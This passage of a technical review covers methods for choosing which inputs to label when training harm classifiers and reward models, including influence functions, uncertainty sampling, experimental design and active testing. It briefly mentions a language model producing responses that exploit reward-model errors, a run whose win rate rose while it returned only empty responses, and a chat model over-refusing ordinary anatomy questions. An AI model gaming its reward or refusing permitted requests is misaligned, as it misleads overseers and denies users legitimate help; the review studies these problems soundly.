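X contains the 75 features for each prompt, Y contains the log-probabilities, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. A negative weight in W means the chat model is less likely to refuse when the corresponding feature is active.

One feature with a large negative weight responded to requests to characterise religious or ethnic groups. On the 50 prompts where it was most active, the chat model refused 32.0% of the time, compared with 42.9% overall. This suggests that the developer should collect more examples on this subject, which neither uncertainty nor an influence score for one output would show as directly.

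To trace the weights to training data, the researchers took one training step on each of 200 candidate examples and calculated how W would change. Some examples mainly changed the wrong part of W. For instance, a refusal to answer a question about anatomy mostly strengthened refusal of ordinary requests for information. Two people reviewed the flagged examples, and the researchers removed those that seemed to have unintended effects, then fine-tuned the chat model on the rest. The model handled 84.0% of 200 test prompts correctly, compared with 79.5% after fine-tuning on all 200 candidates.

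That is a difference of nine prompts from a single training run, and there was no comparison against removing random examples. An automatic rule for removing examples gained one prompt. Before any fine-tuning, the model scored 85.0%, although it refused fewer of the harmful prompts. The linear model predicted refusal correctly only 64% to 70% of the time, and on one set of prompts it beat always guessing the more common answer by less than two points. The method is better suited to suggesting what people should examine than to deciding which examples to delete.

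### What each route misses

The methods developers use on harm classifiers find different errors. Which method can find a given error depends largely on the score the classifier gave the misclassified input.

| Error | High scores | Uncertainty | Clustering | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless input with a score near 1 | Yes | No | By chance | Only if the known failures include harmless inputs |
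| Input with a score near 0.5 | No, if the threshold is higher | Yes | By chance | Only if it resembles a known failure |
| Harmful input with a score near 0, of a kind already reported | No | No | By chance | Yes |
| Harmful input with a score near 0, of a new kind | No | No | If it forms its own cluster | No |

High-score sampling is an underrated way to find confident false alarms. Few inputs in ordinary traffic score near 1, so a modest number of labels covers a large share of them. The phrase "all immigrants." could turn up this way if people often wrote it on its own. Harmful inputs that score near 0 are much harder to find, because nearly all traffic scores near 0.

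The most direct way to find inputs for humans to label is to start from known failures, whether the developer ranks candidates by influence, similarity or links in a graph. But someone has to notice the first failures. Han and Tsvetkov suggest collecting them from users' reports, but groups that rarely report abuse would then contribute few examples, and a classifier could keep missing insults aimed at them.

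Clustering needs no reports, but it depends on how the embeddings represent the inputs. In Han and Tsvetkov's test, the post closest in embedding to a remark demeaning women was a harmless question about sexual harassment law. If a disguised insult sits in a large cluster of ordinary jokes, taking a few examples from every cluster will probably miss it. Krause and Chang's confusable pairs are also limited, because they exist only where the model has labeled some examples "clickbait". A form of clickbait that the model always labels benign, and that resembles nothing it flags, produces no pairs.

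Combining the methods covers more of the table than any one of them alone. Markov and colleagues adjusted their mix as the traffic and the weakest categories changed. They also kept a share of randomly chosen inputs, which a later section discusses as part of testing.

None of these methods reliably reveals that a classifier has learned the wrong feature, even when the method selects an input that the classifier gets wrong. Markov and colleagues looked for such features separately by removing words from training examples one at a time for as long as the classifier's score stayed at 0.8 or above. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe in themselves. People reviewed and labelled the other 3%, which included punctuation marks and fragments of misspelled words, and added them to the training set.

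They also wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with either a group of people or an object, so that only the sentences about people were hateful. Adding 69,000 of these sentences raised the area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551 in a model that had not yet trained on labelled production traffic. Each label followed from the template, so people had to recognise the pattern behind the errors but did not have to label each sentence.

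## Checking and choosing labels for reward models

Researchers have used influence mainly to check existing human preference labels. They have mostly chosen new pairs to label by using uncertainty and rules from experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing which measurements to take.

### Finding planted biases

Min and colleagues took preference pairs from a public dataset of conversations collected by Anthropic and planted errors in the labels. In one set of 15,000 pairs, they switched 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. In another 15,000, they used ratings from two language models to switch 4.17% of the labels to favour the more flattering response. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on each set, then ranked the pairs by how much each one raised the loss on a separate reference set for each bias. The reference set for length held 2,629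 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response, and the one for flattery held 171 pairs in which people had preferred the less flattering response.

The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen planted error ranks above a randomly chosen unaltered label. Entropy is the usual measure for uncertainty sampling. The methods in the last two rows measure how far a pair's activations lie from those of the reference pairs.

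| Ranking | Length | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low confidence in the given label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 |

An AUC of 0.8 still leaves reviewers with a lot to read. To catch 80% of the planted length errors using influence, they would also have to read 33.6% of the unaltered pairs. They would read about 5,500 pairs in total to find 787 errors, or one error in every seven pairs, compared with one in 15 if they checked pairs at random. For flattery, the same calculation gives one in 16 using influence and one in 24 at random.

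Influence also outperformed two language models that picked the more helpful response. At the same false-alarm rate, it found 5.3 percentage points more of the length errors than GPT-4o did, and 14.8 points more of the flattery errors. Both language models are from 2024, and a developer could now use a much stronger one.

The length test was easier than it looks because the reference set already identified length as the relevant feature. The longer response is marked as preferred in every planted length error, and the shorter one in every reference pair. A rule that flagged all pairs with a longer preferred response would therefore catch every planted error. People preferred the longer response in 57% of the held-out pairs, so this rule would have an AUC of very roughly 0.7, better than any of the other baselines. When Min and colleagues instead used reference pairs with longer preferred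 responses, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, almost exactly what reversing the original ranking would give. The ranking had evidently followed length more than quality. The method is useful to a developer who already suspects a length bias, but it would not reveal a bias that nobody had thought of.

### Errors in the original labels

Min and colleagues also ranked the original pairs, without planted errors, and had four people judge the 100 highest-ranked pairs and 100 random ones. Two of the four co-wrote the study, but none could see the original labels.

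| Pairs | Original label wrong | Original label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Top 100 for flattery | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This is the best evidence that influence can direct people to wrong preference labels, since nobody had planted these errors. For length, checking the flagged pairs found 3.6 times as many errors as checking random pairs, and for flattery it found 1.7 times as many. But a person needs to read each flagged pair, because automatically switching all 100 labels flagged for length would have corrected 47 and made 38 correct ones wrong.

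The researchers tried switching labels automatically on the data with planted length errors. They switched the labels with the most harmful estimated influence, retrained the reward model, and measured its accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Training labels | Accuracy where people preferred the shorter response | Accuracy where they preferred the longer one |
|---|---|---|
| With planted errors | 49.9% | 44.9% |
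| Top 6.56% switched | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| Top 9.84% switched | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% |

The gain in the middle column is partly circular, because the same pairs were used as the reference set for choosing which labels to switch. Accuracy on the other pairs fell. Overall accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind, rose from about 47% to 49%, and even the model trained on the original labels reached only 49%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so these figures are little help in judging whether the reward model improved. Switching labels for flattery raised accuracy from 55.6% to 71.9% on pairs where people had preferred the less flattering response, and lowered it from 74.0% to 68.0% on the others.

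### How much the reference set matters

A reference set can be small. In tests with different sizes, the AUC stopped improving at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for flattery. An expert could label that many in a day or two.

The reference set also has to resemble the training data. Min and colleagues replaced the reference set for length with 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset with prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and responses from a newer model. The preferred responses in these pairs were also shorter, but the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.620, barely above the 0.616 from the reward model's confidence alone. A developer therefore can't rely on a public set of expert labels, and would need experts to judge pairs from the same source as the training set.

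### Correcting a labeller instead of a label

Wrong labels often come from a labeller who applies the wrong standard throughout. Min and colleagues simulated this with an expert labeller, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob. Each scored responses by weighting their ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then preferred the response with the higher score. Alice's weights were 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33. One version of Bob had weights of 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3, so he liked long, complicated answers. If one response was rated two points higher for correctness and another two points higher for verbosity, with everything else equal, Alice would prefer the first by 2.74 points and Bob would prefer the second by 3.8.

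Bob labelled 8,218 pairs and Alice only 432. The procedure for correcting Bob had four steps:

1. Train a reward model on Bob's labels.
2. Estimate the influence of each of his labels on the loss on Alice's pairs.
3. Treat the more harmful half of his labels as wrong and the rest as right.
4. Fit new weights that best separate the two halves, and give them to Bob.

Bob initially agreed with Alice on about 73% of pairs, averaged over five sets of starting weights. The new weights raised this agreement by 15.8% and the accuracy of the retrained reward model by 2.2%. Using distances between activations instead of influence gave worse results. About 50 of Alice's pairs were enough.

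This is an attractive use of influence, because correcting one instruction could fix thousands of labels. But the simulation assumes that Bob and Alice agree on all four ratings of every response and differ only in how they weight them. A real non-expert may not notice that an answer is incorrect, and new weights can't fix that. Labellers also don't apply weights exactly, so someone would have to turn the new weights into written guidance, such as "don't reward length".

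### Removing harmful pairs

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, removed suspect pairs instead of correcting them. They trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and measured each training pair's average influence on 100 reference pairs. They estimated the product of the inverse Hessian and the reference gradient iteratively with the conjugate gradient method, which avoids forming the Hessian.

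Removing the 10% of pairs with the most harmful influence raised accuracy by 1.5% over training on the full dataset. The gain was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy of around 60% has a margin of error of about three points. At 10% removal, choosing pairs by influence did give higher accuracy than choosing them at random or by gradient similarity. Removing 15% by influence gave about the same accuracy as the full dataset.

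Gradient similarity was no better than random at finding harmful pairs but was better than influence at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs it rated most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence rated most helpful left accuracy at roughly 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters more for harmful pairs because these conflict with what the rest of the data has taught the model. Koh and Liang's experiment on handwritten digits gives this some support, since leaving out the Hessian, which measures curvature, made harmful images look helpful. However, the two methods agreed strongly about which pairs were worst and hardly at all about which were best. If they chose mostly the same harmful pairs, removing those pairs should have had similar effects, so part of the reported difference on harmful pairs may be noise.

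The data may also have made the task harder than usual. To save computation, the researchers left out the text that the summaries described. A label that favoured the more accurate summary could then look like a mistake, because the reward model could not check accuracy.

### New labels for a language model's own responses

A reward model becomes less reliable as training changes the language model it scores, because the responses drift away from those in the preference data. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, collect labels for these new responses with a method called UGDA:

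1. Train several reward models that share a base model but have separate LoRA weights.
2. Train the language model on their average reward, and save the responses it produces.
3. Keep the half of the responses on which the reward models disagree most.
4. Of those, keep the half with the highest gradient influence on held-out responses that people had preferred.
5. Give each remaining response a new score from 1 to 5, adjust the reward models to match, and train the language model again.

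GPT-4 supplied the new scores in most of the experiments. The researchers found that 84% to 90% of its scores matched those of human labellers, depending on the score.

Step 4 uses LESS, the version of gradient similarity that Jiao and colleagues tested. It measures influence on the language model's training, not the reward model's, which avoids the problem of the unknown label. But it favors responses whose effect on the language model's training would be similar to that of the preferred responses. A strange response that exploits an error in the reward model may have little in common with these, so step 4 could discard it even though it needs a label.

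Sun and colleagues compared UGDA with retraining the reward models on a random 25% of the responses, also scored by GPT-4. With 2-billion-parameter reward models, accuracy on helpfulness pairs was 69.3% for UGDA and 66.4% for random selection. A larger reward model then scored the language models' responses. On helpfulness prompts, the average score was 0.83 for UGDA and 0.69 for random selection. On harmlessness prompts, the averages were 0.80 and 0.61. In a further test, using disagreement and influence together worked better than using either alone or choosing at random.

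These results are promising but sensitive to the share of responses kept in steps 3 and 4. When Sun and colleagues varied these shares, the average on helpfulness prompts ranged from 0.43 to 0.80 in one set of runs. The lowest results were worse than the 0.62 of a language model trained with no new labels.

### Choosing pairs by Fisher information

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, choose new pairs by how much their labels would tell a developer about the reward model's parameters. They consider only the last layer, where the reward is a weighted sum of features. Let d be the difference between the two responses' features, and p the predicted probability that a person would prefer the first. A label on the pair adds

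p(1 − p)ddᵀ

to the Fisher information, whichever response the person prefers.

The two factors often conflict. Uncertainty, p(1 − p), is highest for a tie, but responses that tie may also have nearly identical features. Suppose there is only one feature, with a weight of 1, so that the difference in reward equals the difference in that feature, d. Uncertainty sampling would choose a pair with d = 0, which gives no information because its label would be a coin toss whatever the weight. The information is 0.20 at d = 1 and peaks at 0.44 near d = 2.4, where p is about 0.92. By d = 5 it has fallen to 0.17, because the answer is almost certain. Shen and colleagues compare such a pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner.

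With many features, the information is a matrix, and their D-optimal rule picks the batch that makes its determinant largest. If I is the information from the pairs already chosen, adding one more pair multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p)dᵀI⁻¹d

The last part, dᵀI⁻¹d, is the pair's leverage, so the rule combines uncertainty with weak support. This makes it the closest to the proposal of any method tested on new preference pairs. Unlike squared influence, it has no reference set, so it doesn't measure whether an unusual pair is relevant to anything the developer cares about.

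Trying every possible batch would take far too long, so Shen and colleagues start with all the candidates and score each pair by how much the determinant would fall if that pair had slightly less weight. The score amounts to p(1 − p) times leverage, with the information of the whole pool in place of I, and it gives near-duplicates lower scores. Suppose a pool has ten pairs that differ only in length and one that differs only in politeness, all with p = 0.5. Each length pair scores 0.1 and the politeness pair scores 1, whereas uncertainty sampling would rank all 11 equally.

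The researchers tested eight rules on Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness prompts, using features from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Existing reward models provided the labels. In each round, a rule chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates. They measured how well the new reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was. The D-optimal rule and a version that also accounts for earlier labels did best and varied least between runs, ahead of uncertainty sampling, a core-set method and BatchBALD, a batch version of BALD. Both worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. Comparing responses to different prompts helped every rule, especially uncertainty sampling.

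The last-layer features change whenever the reward model is retrained, and the formula doesn't account for this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the quality of such local approximations for deep reward models has not been fully studied. The review also describes methods that choose the annotator along with the pair. These methods give each annotator a parameter for how reliably they pick the better response, so that difficult pairs can go to the people most likely to judge them well.

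### A guarantee for ranking every pair correctly

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* argues that D-optimal design and similar rules often use labels on comparisons that are already settled. Suppose a reward model estimates the difference in reward between two responses as 2, with a margin of error of 1. The preferred response is already clear, because the whole range is above zero. If the estimate for another pair is 0.1 with a margin of 0.2, either response could be the preferred one. A rule that reduces the largest margin would still choose the first pair for labeling.

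The method instead looks for the mix of labels that minimises the largest value of

√(zᵀH⁻¹z) / |zᵀθ*|

over all pairs. Here z is the pair's features, H the information from the labels, and θ* the true parameters. The numerator is the square root of leverage and the denominator is the true difference in reward. Since θ* is unknown, the algorithm has to estimate it and adjust as labels arrive.

The result guarantees, with a probability the developer chooses, that the reward model will rank every pair in the pool correctly after a finite number of labels. That number depends on the difficulty of the particular pool, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a pair with half the difference in reward needs about four times as many labels. If the rewards are bounded, the main term in the guarantee is the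 best possible up to a constant factor.

The guarantee assumes that preferences exactly follow the Bradley-Terry model with known features, and that no two responses tie. The goal of ranking every pair correctly is also debatable, because it requires the most labels for pairs where people have almost no preference, and mistakes there usually matter least. A safety team would probably accept some errors in ranking two good refusals if the reward model reliably ranked a refusal above instructions for building a weapon.

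### Why two studies of active selection disagree

In 2022, Gleave and Irving reported that choosing comparisons by how much an ensemble of reward models disagreed worked no better than choosing them at random, probably because all the models in the ensemble started from the same language model and made similar errors. Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about newer models.

Both rely on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) also trained reward models. They collected responses to each prompt from 30 language models and used an ensemble to predict each response's reward, with a margin of error. Their DeltaUCB rule picks the two responses with the largest plausible difference in reward. If one response has a predicted reward of 2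 ± 1 and another 0 ± 0.5, the largest plausible difference is 3 − (−0.5) = 3.5. A similar rule, DRTS, draws random plausible rewards for the responses and pairs a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one.

The table shows the improvement over the starting model. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the DPO column and 0.02 in the reward model column as significant.

| How the pair was chosen | Average of four benchmarks after DPO | Reward model benchmark |
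|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Always a 32-billion- against a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Training with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than training on 60,000 randomly chosen pairs. The claim that active selection needs only one-sixth of the labels is based on this result. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed 40,000 pairs to match a model trained on the full original dataset.

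*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing pairs actively rather than at random. The researchers repeatedly sampled responses from the language model in training, chose some pairs for labelling and updated the model. Their active rule first picked the prompts with the most uncertain responses, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. The table gives the share of harmlessness prompts on which the trained model beat its starting point, first with random choice and then with the active rule, averaged over three runs.

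| Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.855 / 0.785 | 0.851 / 0.664 | 0.685 / 0.651 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 0.771 / 0.727 | 0.609 / 0.615 | 0.736 / 0.727 |
| Beaver, a safety reward model | 0.863 / 0.875 | 0.602 / 0.605 | 0.549 / 0.759 |
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 0.737 / 0.965 | 0.979 / 0.967 | 0.789 / 0.974 |

The active rule and random choice each had the higher average in six of the 12 cases, with random choice ahead in all three that used GPT-5-mini. The active rule's three large advantages came with Beaver and DeBERTa, where some of the runs using random choice collapsed. With Gemma-2B and Beaver, accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under random choice and hardly changed under the active rule. Win rates are not very trustworthy in such cases. In one example, the win rate rose above 0.70 even though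 the model ended up returning only empty responses. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may make fragile training more stable but doesn't make it more efficient.

| | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate responses | From 30 models in 12 families | From the model in training |
| What the rule chose | One pair for every prompt | Prompts, then pairs |
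| Models trained | One with 8 billion parameters | Four with about 2 to 7 billion parameters |
| Annotator | A large language model that scored four qualities | Three reward models and the GPT-5 family |
| Main metric | Benchmark scores | Win rate against the starting model |

The candidate pool is the most likely explanation. Both active rules prefer pairs with a large predicted difference in reward. Thirty models of very different sizes provide many such pairs, and random choice often misses them. Several responses from one model to the same prompt tend to be about equally good, which leaves a rule little to choose from. In the last row of Melikidze and colleagues' results, always pairing a large model's response with a small model's gave the best average after DPO without any predictions or a judge, so much of the gain must come from the contrast between the responses.

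The other differences explain less. Melikidze and colleagues found large gains with a model at least as capable, which counts against Oh and colleagues' view that strong pretrained models leave little room for better data. Poor annotators can't be the reason either, because the active rule also failed with judges from the GPT-5 family. A win rate should have been able to detect a gain like DeltaUCB's, which was largest on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that also compares a model's responses with those of another model.

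For a reward model, the right-hand column from Melikidze and colleagues matters most, because Oh and colleagues trained only language models. Random choice did well in that column. Choosing the most uncertain pair added 0.019, just under the threshold for significance, while DeltaUCB added 0.061. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that reward models need variety more than contrast, which would also explain why always comparing the same two Qwen models worked badly.

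### Mixing AI and human labels

In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) reserve trusted labels for pairs that a language model can't reliably label itself. The model answers each question several times. Its most common answer becomes the preferred response and its least common one the rejected response. If even the most common answer is rare, the pair may go to a trusted annotator. Some pairs where the model was consistent may also go to an annotator if the question is unlike any it has been shown to answer correctly, because it may be repeating the same mistake. The model trains on its own labels for the other consistent pairs.

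In one test on school mathematics, four rounds raised accuracy from 23.5% to 43.6% with this method, to 36.6% with uncertainty sampling and to 34.6% with random choice. The method also trained on AI labels and on extra questions that the model wrote, so the choice of pairs explains only part of its lead. Looking for consistent errors is a good idea for safety models too, since uncertainty sampling misses them. But deciding whether two refusals agree is much harder than counting matching answers to a mathematics problem.

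### Simulated annotators and real people

In nearly all these tests of active selection, the labels came from reward models or language models. These labels are cheap enough to allow many repeated runs, but unlike groups of people, the models apply one standard consistently. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) shows how much this difference can matter. Its method tracks uncertainty in a small subspace of the reward model's parameters, and was tested on simulated control tasks such as moving through a maze. With artificial labels that always favoured the better attempt, the method matched or beat others on most tasks. With labels from crowdworkers, no method learned the reward well, and none did better with active selection than with random selection.

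Disagreement between annotators could cause this, because active rules tend to select close calls, which people label least consistently. The result comes from a single experiment that did not involve language, but it is a reason to doubt that savings measured with an artificial judge would carry over to human labellers.

### Influence at an equal label budget

Min and colleagues made a fair comparison of influence and uncertainty for checking existing labels. Each method ranked the same pairs, so reviewers could read the same number from the top of each ranking, and influence found more errors. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's comparison was also fair, because they removed equal numbers of pairs with each method, but the differences were small.

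The closest comparison for choosing what to label next is by Sun and colleagues. UGDA and its random baseline both used 25% of the responses, but UGDA combines influence with disagreement between reward models, so its lead can't be credited to influence alone. Sun and colleagues also tested each part separately, but they don't state how many responses each version selected. The budgets may have been unequal, for example if disagreement alone kept half of the responses and the full method kept a quarter. Also, GPT-4 scored single responses, which is a different task from asking people to compare two.

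No study covered here compares an influence-based rule with D-optimal design, DeltaUCB or uncertainty sampling for choosing new preference pairs, given the same number of human labels. The D-optimal rule's success is indirect evidence that the inverse Hessian helps, because leverage depends on it. None of these studies tests whether a reference set would improve the choice further.

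## Testing whether the chosen labels improved the model

After labelling a chosen batch and retraining, a developer has to find out whether the model improved, and whether it improved more than it would have with the same number of labelled inputs chosen at random. The developer can't test this on the batch itself, because the model has now trained on it, and even before that the batch was a poor sample of the inputs the model will receive in use.

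### Why a chosen batch overstates harm

Selection rules favour inputs that are unusual or difficult for the current model. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, review 164 studies from a field where experts label animal calls and camera-trap pictures. They point out that uncertainty sampling fills the labelled set with borderline cases, so error rates measured on it are too high and thresholds tuned on it don't suit ordinary data.

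Suppose a pool has 10,000 posts, of which 290 are harmful. A classifier gives 1,000 posts a high risk score, including 200 of the harmful ones. The developer labels a random 500 of the high-scoring posts and a random 200 of the other 9,000. The table shows what the developer would find on average.

| Group | Posts | Harmful | Labelled | Harmful among the labelled | Chance of selection | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
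| High risk score | 1,000 | 200 | 500 | 100 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Others | 9,000 | 90 | 200 | 2 | 1/45 | 45 |

Of the 700 labelled posts, 102 are harmful. That is 14.6%, about five times the true rate of 2.9%. To correct the figure, the developer weights each post by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated rate = (100 × 2 + 2 × 45) / (500 × 2 + 200 × 45) = 290 / 10,000 = 2.9%

The same weights correct other measurements, such as the classifier's average loss. Without them, a developer could badly misjudge a threshold. For example, if a classifier catches 80% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, 87% of its flags would be right in a batch with 14.6% harmful posts, but only 54% in ordinary traffic.

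Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still noisy. If labellers had found three harmful posts in the second group instead of two, the estimate would have been 3.35%. The standard error is about 0.64 percentage points, slightly worse than the 0.61 from labelling 700 random posts, even though the batch contains five times as many harmful posts. Labelling 350 posts from each group would have reduced it to 0.50.

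The method also requires every input to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the developer had labelled the 700 posts with the highest scores, the other 9,300 would have had no chance of selection, and the developer could not have used weights to estimate how many of them were harmful. Most influence-based rules select the highest-scoring inputs. McEwen and colleagues therefore recommend validating on a separate, randomly drawn set and counting its labels in the budget.

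### How Pinterest measures violations

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that uses this correction every day at the image-sharing company Pinterest. It estimates prevalence, the share of all views that went to content breaking a policy. In its simplest form, the chance p of drawing an item is proportional to

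views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models, and the small constant gives even items with a score of zero a chance of selection. The estimate is then

prevalence = Σ(views × violation / p) / Σ(views / p)

where "violation" is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. With the same number of labels, this sampling found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations in three policy areas as sampling by views alone. In a simulation, it also gave narrower margins of error. A mistaken risk score mainly widens the margin instead of biasing the estimate, so the measurement doesn't depend on the safety models being right.

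However, a violation that the safety models scored low gets a large weight. Ignoring the small constant, a violation with a risk score of 0.01 has 50 times the weight of one with a score of 0.5. Pinterest tracks this problem with the effective sample size, (Σa)²/Σa², where a is each item's views divided by p. In the example of 700 posts, it would be about 246 if all posts had equal views. That figure is too pessimistic because the formula doesn't account for most of the harm being in the heavily sampled group.

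A language model writes most of the labels, which makes it affordable to label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy. People check a random subsample, and policy experts label a separate set for testing the language model. If the labeller catches a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of harmless items, a standard correction is

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

With r = 0.9, f = 0.01 and a measured rate of 3%, the true rate is about 2.2%, so even a 1% false-alarm rate matters a lot when violations are rare. Pinterest prefers to monitor r and f instead of routinely applying the correction. Dobi and colleagues also found that daily changes often came more from unclear policy decisions or shifts in topic than from sampling error, and more labels would not prevent those changes.

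### Active testing

A developer can also choose test inputs to measure a model's error with fewer labels. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, keep the model fixed and draw test inputs with probabilities that favour those likely to have a high loss. They then weight the losses to remove the bias. If the pool has N inputs and the budget is M labels, the m-th input drawn gets the weight

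v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where q is its chance of selection at that step. Under random selection q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. With N = 1,000 and M = 100, a first input drawn with four times the random chance has a weight of about 0.32, and one drawn with a quarter of it has a weight of about 3.7.

Ideally, each input's chance of selection would be proportional to its actual loss. Suppose two inputs have losses of 1 and 3, which average 2. If their chances of selection are 1/4 and 3/4, their weights are 2 and 2/3, so a single draw gives a weighted loss equal to the average whichever input is selected. The losses are unknown before labelling, so a second model, called the surrogate, predicts the labels, and these predictions are used to calculate the expected losses.

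The choice of surrogate matters because a model's own uncertainty doesn't reveal its confident mistakes. When Kossen and colleagues used an image classifier's own uncertainty to choose test inputs, the classifier underestimated its loss on some images by orders of magnitude, and in one experiment the results were worse than with random selection. An ensemble caught most of these mistakes. In another test, the best surrogate was a random forest, a much simpler model that made different errors. With ensembles, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random testing on two image datasets, and about half as many on a harder one.

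A rule that works well for choosing training inputs can work badly for choosing test inputs. A training rule should avoid inputs that stay ambiguous no matter what the model learns, but these inputs contribute to the error that a test has to measure. Leverage doesn't account for that kind of ambiguity, so it would probably be a poor way to choose test inputs.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, applied the method to language models, mostly Llama 2 models from 2023. To reduce the computation needed for the surrogate, they showed a language model a few labelled examples in its prompt instead of training it. One of their datasets contained sentences from a white-supremacist forum, 11% of which were hate speech. Across four datasets, active testing typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25% to 50% compared with random testing.

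The method failed in one case, on film reviews, because of wrong labels. Of the 45 reviews with the highest loss, 75% were mislabelled, and removing the high-loss reviews solved the problem. A strong surrogate probably gave these reviews a low chance of selection because their correct answers were obvious, so any that were selected had both a large weight and a large loss. A weaker surrogate worked well on the same data.

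Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, also use a second model's labels for the whole pool. They replace each human-labelled loss with

loss − λ × (loss under the second model's label − its average over the pool)

The correction averages zero over the pool, so for any fixed λ the estimate stays unbiased even if the second model is often wrong. Suppose an input has a loss of 2.2 under its human label and 2.0 under the second model's label, and the average loss under the second model's labels is 0.5 over the pool. With λ = 1, the corrected loss is 0.7. When the losses under the two sets of labels agree, the corrected losses vary less and the estimate is more precise, but a badly chosen λ can make it less precise. The method beat earlier ones on tabular data and images. For a harm classifier, a language model that reads the safety policy could supply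 the second set of labels.

### A fair trial of influence

A fair trial would compare influence with random selection, uncertainty sampling and leverage, using the same starting model, pool of inputs and number of human labels for each. Leverage needs no reference set, so comparing it with influence would show whether the reference set helps.

The labels in the reference set have to count toward the labeling budget. If the budget is 5,000 labels and influence needs 500 for its reference set, it can choose only 4,500 new inputs, while random selection can choose 5,000. The model trained on the influence-selected inputs could also train on the reference examples at the end, but those examples could not then be used as test data. Another useful baseline would choose the inputs most similar to the reference set. If it did as well as influence, the improvement would be due to the known failures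 in the reference set rather than the gradients.

McEwen and colleagues found that reported labeling budgets almost never include the validation labels. Only seven of the studies they reviewed allowed a comparison with random selection, and those studies needed 64% fewer labels on average than random selection would. They warn that such figures can be inflated when a pool has many near-duplicates, because a small random sample would then do well too.

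All the rules should be tested on the same random sample of the traffic. But a random sample may contain too few examples of rare harms. In the OpenAI traffic that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.09% of inputs concerned self-harm, so 10,000 random test labels would include about nine examples. If a classifier caught 70% of such content, the standard error on nine examples would be about 15 percentage points. The developer could add test inputs that score high for self-harm and weight them by the inverse of their chance of selection. The developer should also report results for each harm separately, since a large gain on sexual content could hide a loss on threats in a combined score.

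Each comparison also needs several runs with different starting labels, batches and training seeds. Retraining on one fixed batch measures only the noise from training. Suppose recall varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With five runs per rule, the standard error of the difference between two rules is about 1.3 points, so a gain of 2 points could easily be luck. With 16 runs per rule, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (2025) used five random splits of each dataset into training and test data. McEwen and colleagues note that the reported performance of random selection alone has varied by as much as 13% between studies that used the same dataset and settings.

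Random selection also protects against selection rules that fail outright. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) tested several rules on labelling emotions in text. BALD's performance collapsed, while entropy and random selection remained stable. The same model's estimates of ambiguity matched how much annotators disagreed about each emotion, so an uncertainty measure that works for one purpose can fail for another.

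Human labels make repeated runs expensive. The developer could pool the inputs chosen by the different rules, label each one once and reuse the label wherever it is needed. Annotators should see the inputs in random order without knowing which rule chose them, because someone who expects a batch to be full of harmful inputs may judge it more harshly.

### Mistakes by annotators

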